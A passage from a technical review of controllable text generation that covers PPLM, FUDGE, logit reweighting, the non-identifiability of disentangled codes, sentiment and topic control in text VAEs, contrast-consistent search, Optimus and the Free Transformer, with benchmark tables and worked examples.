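Altering the activations more than quadrupled the share of texts on topic but slightly reduced fluency. Choosing among unaltered texts helped little, presumably because GPT-2 seldom wrote about the requested topic by chance. On the five topics that CTRL has codes for, 56.0% of PPLM's texts were on topic, compared with 50.0% of CTRL's, and the two were equally fluent, although CTRL is more than four times as large and had labels throughout its training. Still, nearly half of PPLM's texts were off topic. The full method's share of texts on topic ranged from 27.2% for Military to 69.4% for Politics.

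Word lists are a poor guide to sentiment, so PPLM replaces the list with a small classifier trained on film reviews. The reviews are labelled, so this version doesn't achieve control from unlabelled text. The raters found the requested sentiment in 73.7% of its texts, compared with 19.3% for plain GPT-2. Topic was also generally harder to control than sentiment in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026), which includes PPLM.

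### About the topic, or only in its vocabulary?

Weighted decoding, a cruder method than PPLM, helps to separate the effect of vocabulary from that of topic. It leaves the model's activations unchanged and multiplies the probability of every listed word by 11 before rescaling, which adds 2.4 to the word's logit. Raters judged 35.7% of its texts to be on topic, compared with 47.8% for PPLM. Making the listed words more likely is therefore enough to move a fair number of texts onto the topic, though fewer than PPLM does.

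One likely reason is that altered activations also favour related words that aren't on the list. In a sample for Science, "question" and "philosophers" appear before the first listed word, "laws". Weighted decoding can't directly raise the probability of such words. However, it scored higher than PPLM on Legal (63.3% against 40.6%) and Military (33.3% against 27.2%), though much lower on Space (10.0% against 45.0%). These figures come from separate sets of comparisons, so the smaller difference on Military may mean nothing.

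Some of PPLM's texts are clearly about their topic. With the Military list, "The issue focused on" led to a passage about defence spending, the deployment of troops and control of airspace. With the Religion list at two or three times the usual strength, even "The pizza" led to text about religion, though the claim was absurd: "The pizza has become a symbol of love, and love of God".

With the Space list, however, the same opening produced a restaurant offering "seating space with space to accommodate two additional space spaces". This follows from the objective. The gradient of log(p₁ + … + pₖ) with respect to the logarithm of one word's probability is

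pᵢ / (p₁ + … + pₖ),

so each listed word receives a push in proportion to its current share of the total. Suppose that after "seating" the model gives "space" a probability of 0.02 and the other 17 words 0.0001 together. More than 99% of the push then goes to "space", in the sense that has nothing to do with astronomy. The objective has no way to distinguish the two senses. The Military list contains "general", "major" and "private", and the Science list contains "fact" and "matter", so other topics have the same weakness.

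Some texts fall between these extremes and mention the topic only in passing. One Space sample lists attacks by Islamic State fighters, the use of drones in combat and "space technology research by Russian and American space companies". It would pass a keyword test, but most readers would say it was about conflict. Increasing the strength doesn't help. At ten times the usual step size, a Science text about the potato soon just repeats the word "experiment" endlessly. Altering the activations for only the first 20 tokens reduces this repetition.

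PPLM also optimises only the next word, although a topic develops over many. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, instead train a small classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the completed text will have the attribute. They then choose each word in proportion to

P(a | x₁, …, xᵢ) × p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

FUDGE's classifier scores each of the 200 most likely next words, and the language model stays unchanged. In one text on the topic Space, FUDGE generated the phrase "mysterious ship". "Ship" isn't on the topic's word list, but it led up to "Earth", which is. FUDGE thus steers the text further in advance than PPLM does, but in this task it still steers towards words on a list.

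### Word-level steering in recent models

Researchers still shift logits directly, now in models that also follow instructions. In *Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization*, Braun, Mucsányi and Bahrainian (2025) raised the logits of the 25 most probable words in an LDA topic while Gemma-2B or Llama-3-8B summarised news articles. Each article had two main topics and a human-written summary focused on each.

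They compared three ways of raising the logits:

- Constant Shift adds the same number to each topic word. Adding 5 multiplies a word's odds against an unshifted word by 148, and adding 10 multiplies them by about 22,000. Above 10, the summaries consisted almost entirely of topic words.
- Factor Scaling multiplies the logits. Gemma's logits are mostly negative, so factors above 1 made topic words less likely, while in Llama they had the opposite effect. The summaries generally got worse as the topic scores rose.
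- Threshold Selection acts only on topic words that already have at least a minimum probability, such as 0.005, and raises them to the level of the most likely word or slightly above. It raised the topic scores without lowering the measured quality.

Threshold Selection is the most sensible of these because the model still determines where a topic word would fit. But all three topic scores measure vocabulary, using the same LDA model that supplied the words, so a method that inserts those 25 words will score well. Braun and colleagues did no human evaluation, and similarity to the human-written summaries provides little independent support. For Constant Shift, two of the three similarity measures stayed stable as the topic scores rose. In one set-up with Gemma, similarity improved whether topic words were made more or less likely, so the improvement can't be due to topical focus.

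Prompting the models to focus on the topic, with the 25 topic words listed, roughly doubled the topic scores but lowered the quality of the summaries. Braun and colleagues think the quality fell because the models repeated the instructions, including the topic words, at the start of the summary. If so, the repeated topic words also inflated the topic scores.

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) also shifts logits without training, using scores computed from the word statistics of a corpus. Its tests cover reading level, politeness and toxicity, so they don't show how well the method would control topic.

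*Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes a model with thousands of learned components called prototypes, each of which raises the logits of certain words. A user can amplify one prototype until its largest contribution matches the highest logit the model would otherwise produce. Amplifying a prototype for consumer technology led the model to write "The best way to learn more about the Internet is via the Internet". Amplifying one for the court system led it to describe the founding of a state in stages, including its first public university, while repeatedly returning to courts and legal systems. Both samples stay closer to their topic than the pizza restaurant sample did, but they rely heavily on repeating the topic's name.

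### Better tests of topic

Counting keywords is still common, but *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) objects that it gives high scores to texts in which the keyword adds no meaning. The paper instead has GPT-4o write sentences that use each keyword in the intended sense, then measures how closely the generated text resembles them. The restaurant example containing "space spaces" should score badly on this test.

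The opening words can also make control look better than it is. In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025), models continued the first 8 to 12 words of real web pages on six topics. Texts generated without any control already scored at least 91% on average, probably because the openings revealed the topic. The proposed method reached 98.9%, but a user could have achieved most of that score just by typing an opening. PPLM's neutral openings make a harder and more informative test, because GPT-2 reached the topic from them only 11% of the time.

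### Topics made of features instead of words

*Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) adapts LDA, a topic model, to describe each topic as a distribution over sparse autoencoder features instead of words. The autoencoder extracts these features from a language model's hidden states. In principle, this could separate the two senses of "space" if they activate different features. A topic's features also provide a steering vector, a direction that can be added to the hidden states during generation.

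Steering in this way made the generated text more relevant to the topic, while its perplexity stayed close to that of ordinary text. In a further test on real documents, removing a topic's features from the hidden states made documents on that topic less probable relative to others, and adding the steering vector made them more probable. The effect was largest when the vector included all the topic's features. Because the test measures the probability of every word in a document, repeating a single keyword wouldn't be enough to pass it, though favouring the topic's general vocabulary still might be.

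## Can unlabelled text single out sentiment, and can the code then be changed?

A code can contain plenty of information about sentiment without having one part that controls it. Bosc and Vincent measured how well a classifier could recover the label from the whole code. A user who wants favourable reviews needs one part of the code that changes only the sentiment, and a decoder that still writes sensible text after the change, but training on unlabelled text doesn't guarantee either.

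### Rotating the code

Suppose that a VAE has learned an ideal code with two components. The first, s, is positive for praise and negative for complaint. The second, t, is positive for football and negative for cooking. Under the prior they are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees to get two new components:

u = (s + t) / √2 and v = (t − s) / √2.

| Text | s | t | u | v |
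|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, football | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Complaint, football | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Praise, cooking | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Complaint, cooking | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Both new components mix the two attributes. With v at zero, turning up u changes a complaint about cooking into praise for football.

We can't tell which version is right from unlabelled text, however much we have. The prior density depends only on s² + t², which equals u² + v², so u and v are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. The decoder first recovers s = (u − v)/√2 and t = (u + v)/√2, then continues as before. Every text therefore has exactly the same probability as under the original model. The same is true of a rotation by any angle other than 45 degrees.

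Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it. In this example, the plane containing sentiment and topic may be identifiable, but the sentiment axis isn't. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) includes a linear version of the problem. If the observations are Gc, where c is a Gaussian code and G is a matrix, their distribution depends only on GGᵀ. Replacing G with GR, where R is any rotation, leaves this product unchanged.

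### The general theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that replacing the Gaussian with a prior that lacks its rotational symmetry doesn't solve the problem. For any continuous code z with at least two independent components, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z.

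The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each component with its percentile, the probability of a value at least that low. The result is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Turn each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that contains no zeros. The components remain independent standard Gaussians, but each is now a mixture of all the old ones.
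4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distribution.

As in the rotation example, a decoder that first inverts f gives each text the same probability as the original decoder does. A method that uses only the texts can't distinguish the two models, so if its code separates one model's attributes, it mixes the other's.

The theorem doesn't cover codes with only a few possible values, such as praise or complaint, but these can be ambiguous too. Squires and Ravikumar give an abstract example that can be restated in terms of reviews. Suppose half of all reviews consist of the word "good" and half of the word "fine". Perhaps half the customers are pleased and write "good", and the other half are displeased and write "fine". Or perhaps three quarters are pleased, and a third of them write "fine", as does everyone who is displeased. Both accounts fit the reviews perfectly, but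 a customer who writes "fine" is certainly displeased under the first and equally likely to be pleased or displeased under the second.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods find the right axes in practice. They trained more than 12,000 VAEs on seven sets of images, using six training objectives designed to encourage separate components. They scored the codes against known attributes of the images, such as an object's shape and position. They tried each objective at six strengths and ran every combination with 50 random seeds.

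The choice of objective explained an average of 37% of the variance in the scores. Objective and strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, so a lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

They also could not reliably identify, without labels, the runs that had happened to score well. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the ELBO showed no consistent relation to the scores. Settings that had worked on one set of images did at least as well as a random choice on another set 59.3% of the time, when judged by the same measure. The images were mostly simple, with a fixed list of attributes, and none of the experiments used text. Text is unlikely to be easier, since nobody can list all the ways in which two reviews differ.

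### Assumptions that favour some axes

The theorem shows that no method works for every possible model, but Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. The hidden coin from the beginning of this account is an example. If the symbols are independent once Z is known, strings of three or more symbols determine how often Z is 1 and how often each side produces a 1, but not which side is which. This result depends on the independence assumption, because a decoder that also uses the preceding symbols can produce the same strings with a different code or with none. This is another argument for the unigram decoder, which makes the same assumption about words.

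An ordinary VAE also favours some axes over others, though more weakly, because its encoder outputs a separate variance for each component and can't represent correlations between them. Suppose that a text gives fairly good evidence of its sentiment but none of its topic, so that the true posterior has variance 0.25 for s and 1 for t. The encoder can match this posterior exactly. After the 45-degree rotation the two components are correlated, and the best available match raises the loss by 0.22 nats, which is less than the variation between Bosc and Vincent's training runs on Yelp. The favoured axes are also just those the encoder can estimate independently, and they needn't be sentiment and topic.

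Recent results for language models have the same limitation. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reviews a theorem about a class of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. Under a technical assumption, if two such models give exactly the same predictions, the hidden states they predict from are related by an invertible linear map. That map could be a rotation, so the theorem doesn't single out an axis. The paper also shows that two models with nearly the same predictions can have very different hidden states.

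*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) is more encouraging. It assumes that hidden concepts generate the text, and proves that next-token prediction approximately recovers the log-probabilities of those concepts, again up to a linear transformation. The approximation is better when the text nearly determines the concepts. If sentiment is one of these concepts, a linear probe should be able to recover it, but identifying the sentiment direction requires labels.

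### Empty regions in the code

Sometimes one dimension of the code lines up with sentiment, but changing it still fails. Xu, Cheung and Cao (2020), in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, trained a VAE with an 80-dimensional code on Yelp restaurant reviews, using the extra encoder training of He and colleagues and a reduced weight on the KL term. The sign of one dimension predicted sentiment with about 75% accuracy, while the other dimensions were close to 50%. Training had therefore more or less isolated sentiment, at least on these reviews.

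They then encoded reviews, changed that component and decoded the result. A small change usually left the sentiment as it was, and a large one reversed it but lost the content. For example, the largest change turned a complaint about a pizza without toppings into praise for the service and "top notch" food in Charlotte.

Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the decoder was not trained on such codes, since during training it receives only codes that the encoder produces for real texts. The distribution of all these codes is called the aggregated posterior, and nothing forces it to fill the space evenly. Where there is a gap, the decoder's behaviour is unpredictable. They call this latent vacancy.

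They tested the explanation in two ways. First, they measured how probable the codes of 1,000 test reviews were under the aggregated posterior before and after the change. Larger changes made the codes less probable. This is weak evidence for gaps, because their largest change moved the component to the most extreme value found in training, which is at the edge of the distribution by definition.

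The other test looks for gaps directly. An algorithm from topology groups nearby codes and links groups that overlap. The densest part of the distribution formed one connected piece for a VAE trained on images of handwritten characters, but many separate pieces for the text VAE, whether the algorithm used coarse or fine groups. The comparison covered only one collection of images and one of text, so it doesn't establish that text always behaves this way. But *The Illusion of Control* found that the decoders of models trained with labels also handled unfamiliar codes badly.

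### Confining the code to a triangle

Xu and colleagues prevent the gaps by restricting where part of the code can go. They split it into 16 components for the main differences between texts and 64 for everything else. An LSTM encodes the larger part as usual. The smaller part depends only on the average of the text's word vectors, which come from GloVe, a set of vectors already trained on other text. Its mean is

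μ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃,

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are learned vectors and the weights p₁, p₂ and p₃ are positive and add up to 1. All the means therefore lie in a triangle with the three vectors as its corners. To set the sentiment, a user replaces the smaller part with one of the corners and keeps the rest of the code.

Two additions to the loss make this work. The first keeps the corner vectors at right angles and fixes their squared length at α = 100. The squared length of μ is then α(p₁² + p₂² + p₃²), which is at least α/3, so the KL can't fall below 16.7 nats. As with delta-VAEs, a minimum KL doesn't guarantee that different texts get different codes. The second addition therefore compares each text with randomly chosen other texts. It lowers the loss when the text's own mean matches the encoder's raw output for that text better than the other texts' means do, which spreads the texts over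 the triangle.

In the Yelp evaluation, each model had to reverse the sentiment of a review while keeping its content. Accuracy is the share of outputs that a separate classifier assigned to the requested sentiment. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and change | Accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, one standard deviation | 51.0% | 4.0 |
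| VAE, two standard deviations | 78.4% | 1.5 |
| VAE, most extreme value | 98.2% | 0.6 |
| VAE with extra encoder training, one standard deviation | 26.8% | 27.9 |
| VAE with extra encoder training, two standard deviations | 57.5% | 11.7 |
| VAE with extra encoder training, most extreme value | 88.1% | 4.6 |
| Triangle | 60.2% | 33.7 |
| Triangle without fixed corners | 10.8% | 33.3 |
| Triangle without the comparison of texts | 12.3% | 49.3 |

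At its most extreme setting, the first VAE had almost perfect accuracy, but its output had nothing to do with the original review. The triangle was about as accurate as the better VAE at two standard deviations, and its BLEU score was nearly three times as high. Removing either addition almost eliminated the control.

In a separate comparison with methods trained on labels, the triangle model reached 66.7% accuracy and a BLEU of 35.5. The best label-trained method that, like the triangle model, trained its decoder from scratch reached 88.1% and 36.7. Human rewrites scored only 70.1% and 25.3, and Xu and colleagues warn that such scores don't agree well with human judgement. The samples are mixed in quality. For example, "This is a horrible venue" became "this is a great place for celebrating friends", which is positive but adds a detail about celebrating friends that wasn't in the original.

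The result also depends on the encoder's input. When the smaller part of the code came from an LSTM reading the raw text, all the texts collapsed onto one corner. This agrees with Bosc and Vincent's finding that removing word order helps, since averaged word vectors ignore word order. But a code built from averaged word vectors, like any code based on word counts, can't show which word a "not" applies to, so these experiments don't separate control over sentiment from control over favourable and unfavourable vocabulary.

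The same method, with ten corners instead of three, found the four topics of AGNews about as well as LDA did. Xu and colleagues also switched corners in the middle of a sentence. When they switched a report on an Olympic basketball victory from sports to business, it ended "with a surge in crude oil prices". But a sentence about the stock market did not change after a switch to world news or to sports, so the words already written can apparently outweigh the code.

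### The most prominent contrast

Xu and colleagues say the smaller part of their code captures whatever factors dominate the data. Sentiment could plausibly be the dominant factor in restaurant reviews, but texts in another collection might differ mainly in length, dialect or source website.

The clearest demonstration of this problem comes from research on what language models know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in a model's hidden states that separates true answers from false ones. For sentiment, it completes the same review once with "positive" and once with "negative". A probe then turns the two hidden states into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the completion is true. Training minimises

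(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, the second pushes one of them towards zero, and neither uses labels.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that this loss can't identify sentiment or truth, because any yes-or-no property of the review can minimise it. For example, if p⁺ is 1 for reviews that mention a dog and 0 for the others, and p⁻ is the reverse, both terms are zero and the probe detects dogs. Farquhar and colleagues compare this result with the theorem on separating attributes. The proof doesn't show which property a probe will learn in practice, so they planted some distractions.

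One experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, contrast-consistent search and two standard methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, all predicted sentiment well. When "Banana" was added to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, all three methods fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment. Principal component analysis and clustering recovered the added word instead. Contrast-consistent search recovered it perfectly for many of its 50 random seeds, but not for others. The hidden states still contained the sentiment, but it was no longer the most prominent difference between them.

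A more realistic distraction was the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or its opposite, again added at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's, though Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may only have detected whether her word matched the one that completed the prompt. Real reviews often report other people's opinions, so a sentiment direction could also track those instead of the reviewer's.

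The effect was weaker for topic. In a test on encyclopedia entries, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company. Almost half the probes from contrast-consistent search learned her wrong answers, while probes from the other two methods mostly tracked the correct topic. A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts the criticism and tries to repair the method by changing its normalisation step. Contrast-consistent search already subtracts the average difference between the two completions, which would otherwise be the most prominent contrast, but the next most prominent may not be the intended one either. Removing unwanted contrasts may make sentiment the most prominent, but it doesn't specify that sentiment is what the user wants. Farquhar and colleagues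 expect the problem to persist in more sophisticated methods, because a capable model needs to represent the opinions of many different people.

### How many labels it takes to name an axis

Xu and colleagues used ten positive and ten negative labelled sentences to decide which corner of their triangle represented each sentiment. They encoded the sentences and matched each sentiment to the corner with the highest average weight. If both sentiments matched the same corner, they gave positive sentiment the corner with its second-highest average weight. For the ordinary VAE, they found the sentiment component by checking all 80 components on a labelled validation set, whose size they don't state.

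Twenty labels would hardly have been enough for that search. A component unrelated to sentiment has a 4% chance of separating 20 labelled sentences with at least 75% accuracy in one direction or the other, so about three of 79 such components would be expected to do so by luck. With 100 labels, each component's chance is less than one in a million. The number of labels needed depends mainly on how many candidates there are and how cleanly the right one separates the texts.

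About a hundred labels were also enough in a follow-up study on images. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained VAEs without labels, then used either 100 or 1,000 labelled images to select the best ones. The model ranking from 100 images generally agreed well with the ranking from 10,000. It remained useful when they made a tenth of the labels random or reduced each attribute to at most five values. Using the labels in training as well gave better codes than using them only for selection. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, few labels are enough to match learned variables to human concepts, but its tests use causal representation learning benchmarks, not text.

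These counts leave out some human guidance. Locatello and colleagues argue that choosing a model by looking at its output is also supervision and that researchers should report it. Xu and colleagues set the weight of the KL term by reading generated sentences. In contrast-consistent search, the prompt is a question about sentiment with the words "positive" and "negative" as options, so the user has named the attribute before the search begins.

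Many published methods use labels more heavily. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025), a survey of text autoencoders, lists many models for sentiment and topic whose training included a classifier. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds concepts into the model as separate units, so the output is an explicit linear function of them. The paper notes that this structure alone doesn't make the concepts useful, and trains the known ones on labelled passages.

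Even a feature correctly matched to sentiment may affect other attributes, and only changing the feature reveals this. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known sentiment, subject area, tense and voice, and looked for these attributes in two small language models. Probes trained with labels usually found them much better than sparse autoencoders did. Most of the autoencoders' features responded to only one attribute, but when they turned up the feature that best matched each attribute, the intended attribute changed less, on average, than all the unrelated ones combined.

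## Do latent codes work better in large Transformers?

Transformers can keep using a latent code if their training includes a suitable countermeasure to posterior collapse, and several of them predict text or solve problems better than a similar network without a code. Researchers have hardly tested whether these codes control sentiment or topic. The best result for sentiment comes from the oldest of these models and relied on 444,000 labelled reviews.

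### Two pretrained models joined into one

*Optimus* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2020) builds a sentence VAE from two pretrained Transformers, with BERT (110 million parameters) as the encoder and GPT-2 (117 million) as the decoder. GPT-2 receives the latent code in two ways. One matrix turns the code into an extra vector for each layer, which the layer can attend to as if it were an earlier token. Another matrix turns it into a vector that the model adds to each token's embedding. When tested separately, the first method worked much better, perhaps because it gives every layer direct access to the code.

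They trained the joined model on about two million Wikipedia sentences. To prevent collapse, they used free bits with a separate minimum for each component and repeated the annealing schedule ten times. The KL term had no weight during the first half of each cycle, so the model trained much like a plain autoencoder. They then trained both this model and GPT-2 for one pass through each test collection. In the table, "information" is the estimated number of nats the code carries about the text, and SNLI is a collection of simple English sentences.

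| Collection | GPT-2: perplexity | Optimus, minimum 0.05: perplexity | Information | Optimus, minimum 0.5: perplexity | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 24.2 | 23.6 | 3.8 | 26.7 | 7.6 |
| Yelp | 23.4 | 22.0 | 2.5 | 22.8 | 7.7 |
| Yahoo | 22.0 | 22.3 | 5.3 | 23.1 | 8.9 |
| SNLI | 19.7 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

A decoder this strong can therefore use a code and still predict text about as well as before, or better. The comparison somewhat favours Optimus, because GPT-2 had no extra training on Wikipedia sentences. The table also doesn't show what the code contains. Telling praise from complaint takes at most 0.69 nats, so even the smallest of these codes could also hold a lot of other information.

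Optimus allows a kind of control without any labelled collection. A user picks two sentences, A and B, and adds the difference between their codes to the code of a third sentence C:

z = z_B − z_A + z_C.

When A was "a girl makes a silly face" and B was "two soccer players are playing soccer", the sentence "a girl poses for a picture" became "two soccer players are at a soccer game". A sentence about a little boy eating soup became "two men are in baseball practice". All five published outputs for this pair are about sport, so the topic did change. But the outputs also lost the girl, the picture and the soup, and the evidence is a handful of examples.

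To control sentiment, Li and colleagues trained Optimus on short Yelp reviews without using the labels and froze its weights. They then used the labels of all 444,000 training reviews to train a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce codes for a requested label and another learns to tell them from the codes of real reviews. Optimus decoded the produced codes into new reviews, which had the requested sentiment 99.8% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the best of three earlier methods.

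Because the weights were frozen, the labels couldn't change what the code stored or how the decoder used it. They only taught the GAN which codes go with which sentiment. So the code learned from unlabelled text already had some regions that reliably decode to praise and others that reliably decode to complaint, which is better evidence of control than any of the LSTM models provided. The obvious weakness is the number of labels, since Xu and colleagues needed only twenty to label the corners of their triangle, although their control was much less accurate.

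Optimus might also have needed far fewer labels. Li and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on features from its encoder with between 1 and 10,000 labelled reviews per class, and these beat classifiers trained on BERT's features at every size. But the features came from the encoder's last layer instead of from z, and the classifiers only detected sentiment rather than controlling it in generated text. The generation experiment also doesn't show how much of the control works through the opening words, which reveal a lot about sentiment in short Yelp reviews.

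### Later language-model VAEs

Most of the work that followed Optimus either used labels or controlled something other than sentiment and topic. Fleuret mentions a 2021 extension that trains the code to predict a story's topic. The code still learns from labels, but another model supplies them, so nobody has to label the stories by hand.

*Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* applies Optimus and newer VAEs mainly to short scientific explanations. One of these VAEs uses the 0.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 as its decoder. The thesis covers control of the parts of a sentence, its syntax and the type of inference it expresses. One experiment moves the code so that "water" becomes "something", and another replaces the verb "cause" with "mean". A user could make these local changes by editing the sentence. The thesis also compares two versions of an added network that rearranges the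 code, one trained without supervision and one trained with information about which sentences share a role and a word. The supervised version separated the roles better, as the theorem of Locatello and colleagues would suggest.

### Fitting a code to each text

Latent codes can be inferred without an encoder. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation*, give every training text its own means and variances and improve them by gradient ascent on the ELBO, typically for 16 steps. They then update the decoder once before moving on to the next texts. Kim and colleagues had refined codes in a similar way for LSTMs, but started from an encoder's output.

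When Kong and colleagues trained the same kind of model with an encoder, it collapsed severely despite careful annealing. Like He and colleagues, they attributed this to the untrained encoder. An encoder uses one set of weights for all texts and can easily end up only making the KL small, whereas separate values for each text can follow the posterior from the start.

The code consists of several vectors for each layer, and the decoder sees only the preceding 256 tokens, so in longer texts the vectors have to carry information from one part to another. On web text, the largest model, with 76 million parameters, had a perplexity of 3.05, compared with 11.5 for a version of GPT-2 about ten times its size.

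Such a low perplexity doesn't imply that the vectors represent anything global. They may simply store individual words, because the program fits them to the same text that the decoder then predicts. Users also don't choose the vectors. The program fits them to the user's prompt and generates the continuation from there. Kong and colleagues list results for prediction, arithmetic and text generation, but none for setting a sentiment or topic.

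### A random code in the middle of the network

Fleuret's Free Transformer is the largest of these models, with up to 8 billion parameters. Its purpose is to let a language model make the kind of decision that the hidden coin represents before it writes the words that depend on it. It differs from an ordinary Transformer in the middle of the network:

1. The first half of the layers processes the tokens as usual.
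2. Each token position receives a code of 16 bits, which can take 65,536 values. During generation, the program draws the code at random, with every value equally likely.
3. A matrix turns the code into a vector. The next layer adds this vector to the keys and values it computes from, but leaves the queries (the vectors that determine what each position looks for) unchanged.
4. The remaining layers process the result and predict the next token.

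During training, an encoder produces codes that fit the text. It reuses the first half of the network and adds one layer, which attends to the whole text in both directions. That layer uses the same learned vector as its query at every position. Fleuret chose this to discourage the encoder from translating each token into a code and to make it capture properties of the whole sequence. Because the encoder needs only one extra layer, it adds about 3% to the computation.

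The training loss is the ordinary prediction loss plus

(1/T) × Σₜ max(0, KLₜ − κ),

where T is the number of tokens and KLₜ is the KL divergence of the code at position t. This is free bits applied to each token separately, with κ as the allowance.

The model therefore has no single code for the whole text. At half a bit per token, the codes for a 100-token review can carry 50 bits without penalty. Recording whether the review is favourable takes at most one of those bits. Even if training put the sentiment into the codes, a user would still have to find out which positions and values contain it.

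### What the code holds as the allowance grows

To see what the codes contain, Fleuret trained a small version on artificial strings. Each string has 64 underscores, with one capital letter repeated eight times at a random place. Every character then has a 1 in 16 chance of turning into an exclamation mark. A prompt before the string gives the letter, so the model has to generate only the position and the exclamation marks.

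Fleuret then generated groups of strings, using the same codes for every string in a group. Anything the strings in a group share beyond the prompt must come from the codes.

| Allowance per token | Allowance for 64 tokens | What strings with the same codes share |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 bit | 1 bit | nothing noticeable |
| 1/8 bit | 8 bits | the position of the letters, to within a few places |
| 1 bit | 64 bits | the position and most of the exclamation marks |
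| 8 bits | 512 bits | nearly everything, but the strings are wrong |

The order fits how much information each part takes. The eight letters can start in 57 places, so their position takes log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8 bits. The exclamation marks take about 0.34 bits per character, or 21.6 bits in all. One bit is too few for the position, 8 bits are enough for the position but not for the marks as well, and 64 bits are enough for both.

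With 8 bits per token, the encoder can copy the whole string into the codes, and the decoder learns to rely on that copy. During generation, the codes are random and don't contain a valid string, so the letter appears in scattered fragments in the output. Prokhorov and colleagues saw a similar breakdown in sentence VAEs at 100 nats.

The result at 1/8 bit is encouraging because, without any labels, the model stored a property of the whole string before it stored the noise. Changing the codes also moved the letters. But each model's strings all came from the same prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether a given set of codes would put a different letter in the same place. The right allowance also depends on how much information the attribute contains. That is easy to calculate for these strings, but for ordinary text nobody knows which other properties would use up the allowance before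 sentiment did.

### Better benchmark scores, but no test of sentiment

Fleuret next trained models on ordinary text and code, without tuning the training settings for the new design. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for ordinary Transformers and for Free Transformers with an allowance of half a bit per token.

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters: ordinary | Free | 8 billion, 200 billion tokens: ordinary | Free | 8 billion, 1 trillion tokens: ordinary | Free |
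|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 5.5 | 7.9 | 15.9 | 18.9 | 26.8 | 29.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 11.2 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 30.6 | 42.8 | 44.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.5 | 2.7 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 32.1 | 33.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25.2 | 26.1 | 35.9 | 39.8 | 59.2 | 62.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.9 | 19.9 | 35.6 | 45.0 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 58.3 | 61.4 | 70.5 | 63.2 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
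| TriviaQA (facts) | 20.5 | 19.0 | 44.0 | 44.3 | 58.3 | 57.7 |

Programming scores improved consistently, and MMLU and CommonsenseQA scores improved once the models did clearly better than guessing. Factual recall did not improve. Some of the differences are probably noise. With 8 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the CommonsenseQA score was 29.2 with an allowance of a quarter of a bit, 45.0 with half a bit and 34.6 with one bit, and the allowance itself seems unlikely to matter that much. However, Fleuret chose half a bit before the long run, so the improvement in that run is not a result of picking the best of several settings afterwards.

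In the slides of a talk, Fleuret adds a second long run with an allowance of one bit. It did better than the half-bit model in mathematics (34.7) but slightly worse than the ordinary Transformer on HumanEval+ (26.2). Fleuret concludes that the method seems to work, though it is unclear whether the gains will last at very large scale.

At 4 bits per token, models of both sizes failed in the same way as on the artificial strings. The encoder passed the tokens themselves through the codes, so the prediction loss collapsed, and the benchmark scores did too. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter model has a loss of about 1.8 nats (2.6 bits) per token, so 2 bits per token are too few to convey the whole text, while 4 are more than enough.

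Below that point the codes made little difference to prediction. The losses at the various allowances differed by only about 0.01 nats per token. Over a 100-token review that is one nat, which is enough to encode a sentiment label but could equally be part of the information about one unusual word.

Fleuret never tested the example that motivates the design, a model that decides in advance whether a review will be favourable. The paper examines what the codes contain only on the artificial strings, and evaluates models trained on ordinary text with benchmarks like those in the table. The benchmark results show that random codes can help a large model answer questions, perhaps by letting it commit to an approach early, but they don't show whether any code corresponds to sentiment.

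### Splitting a finished model by strategy

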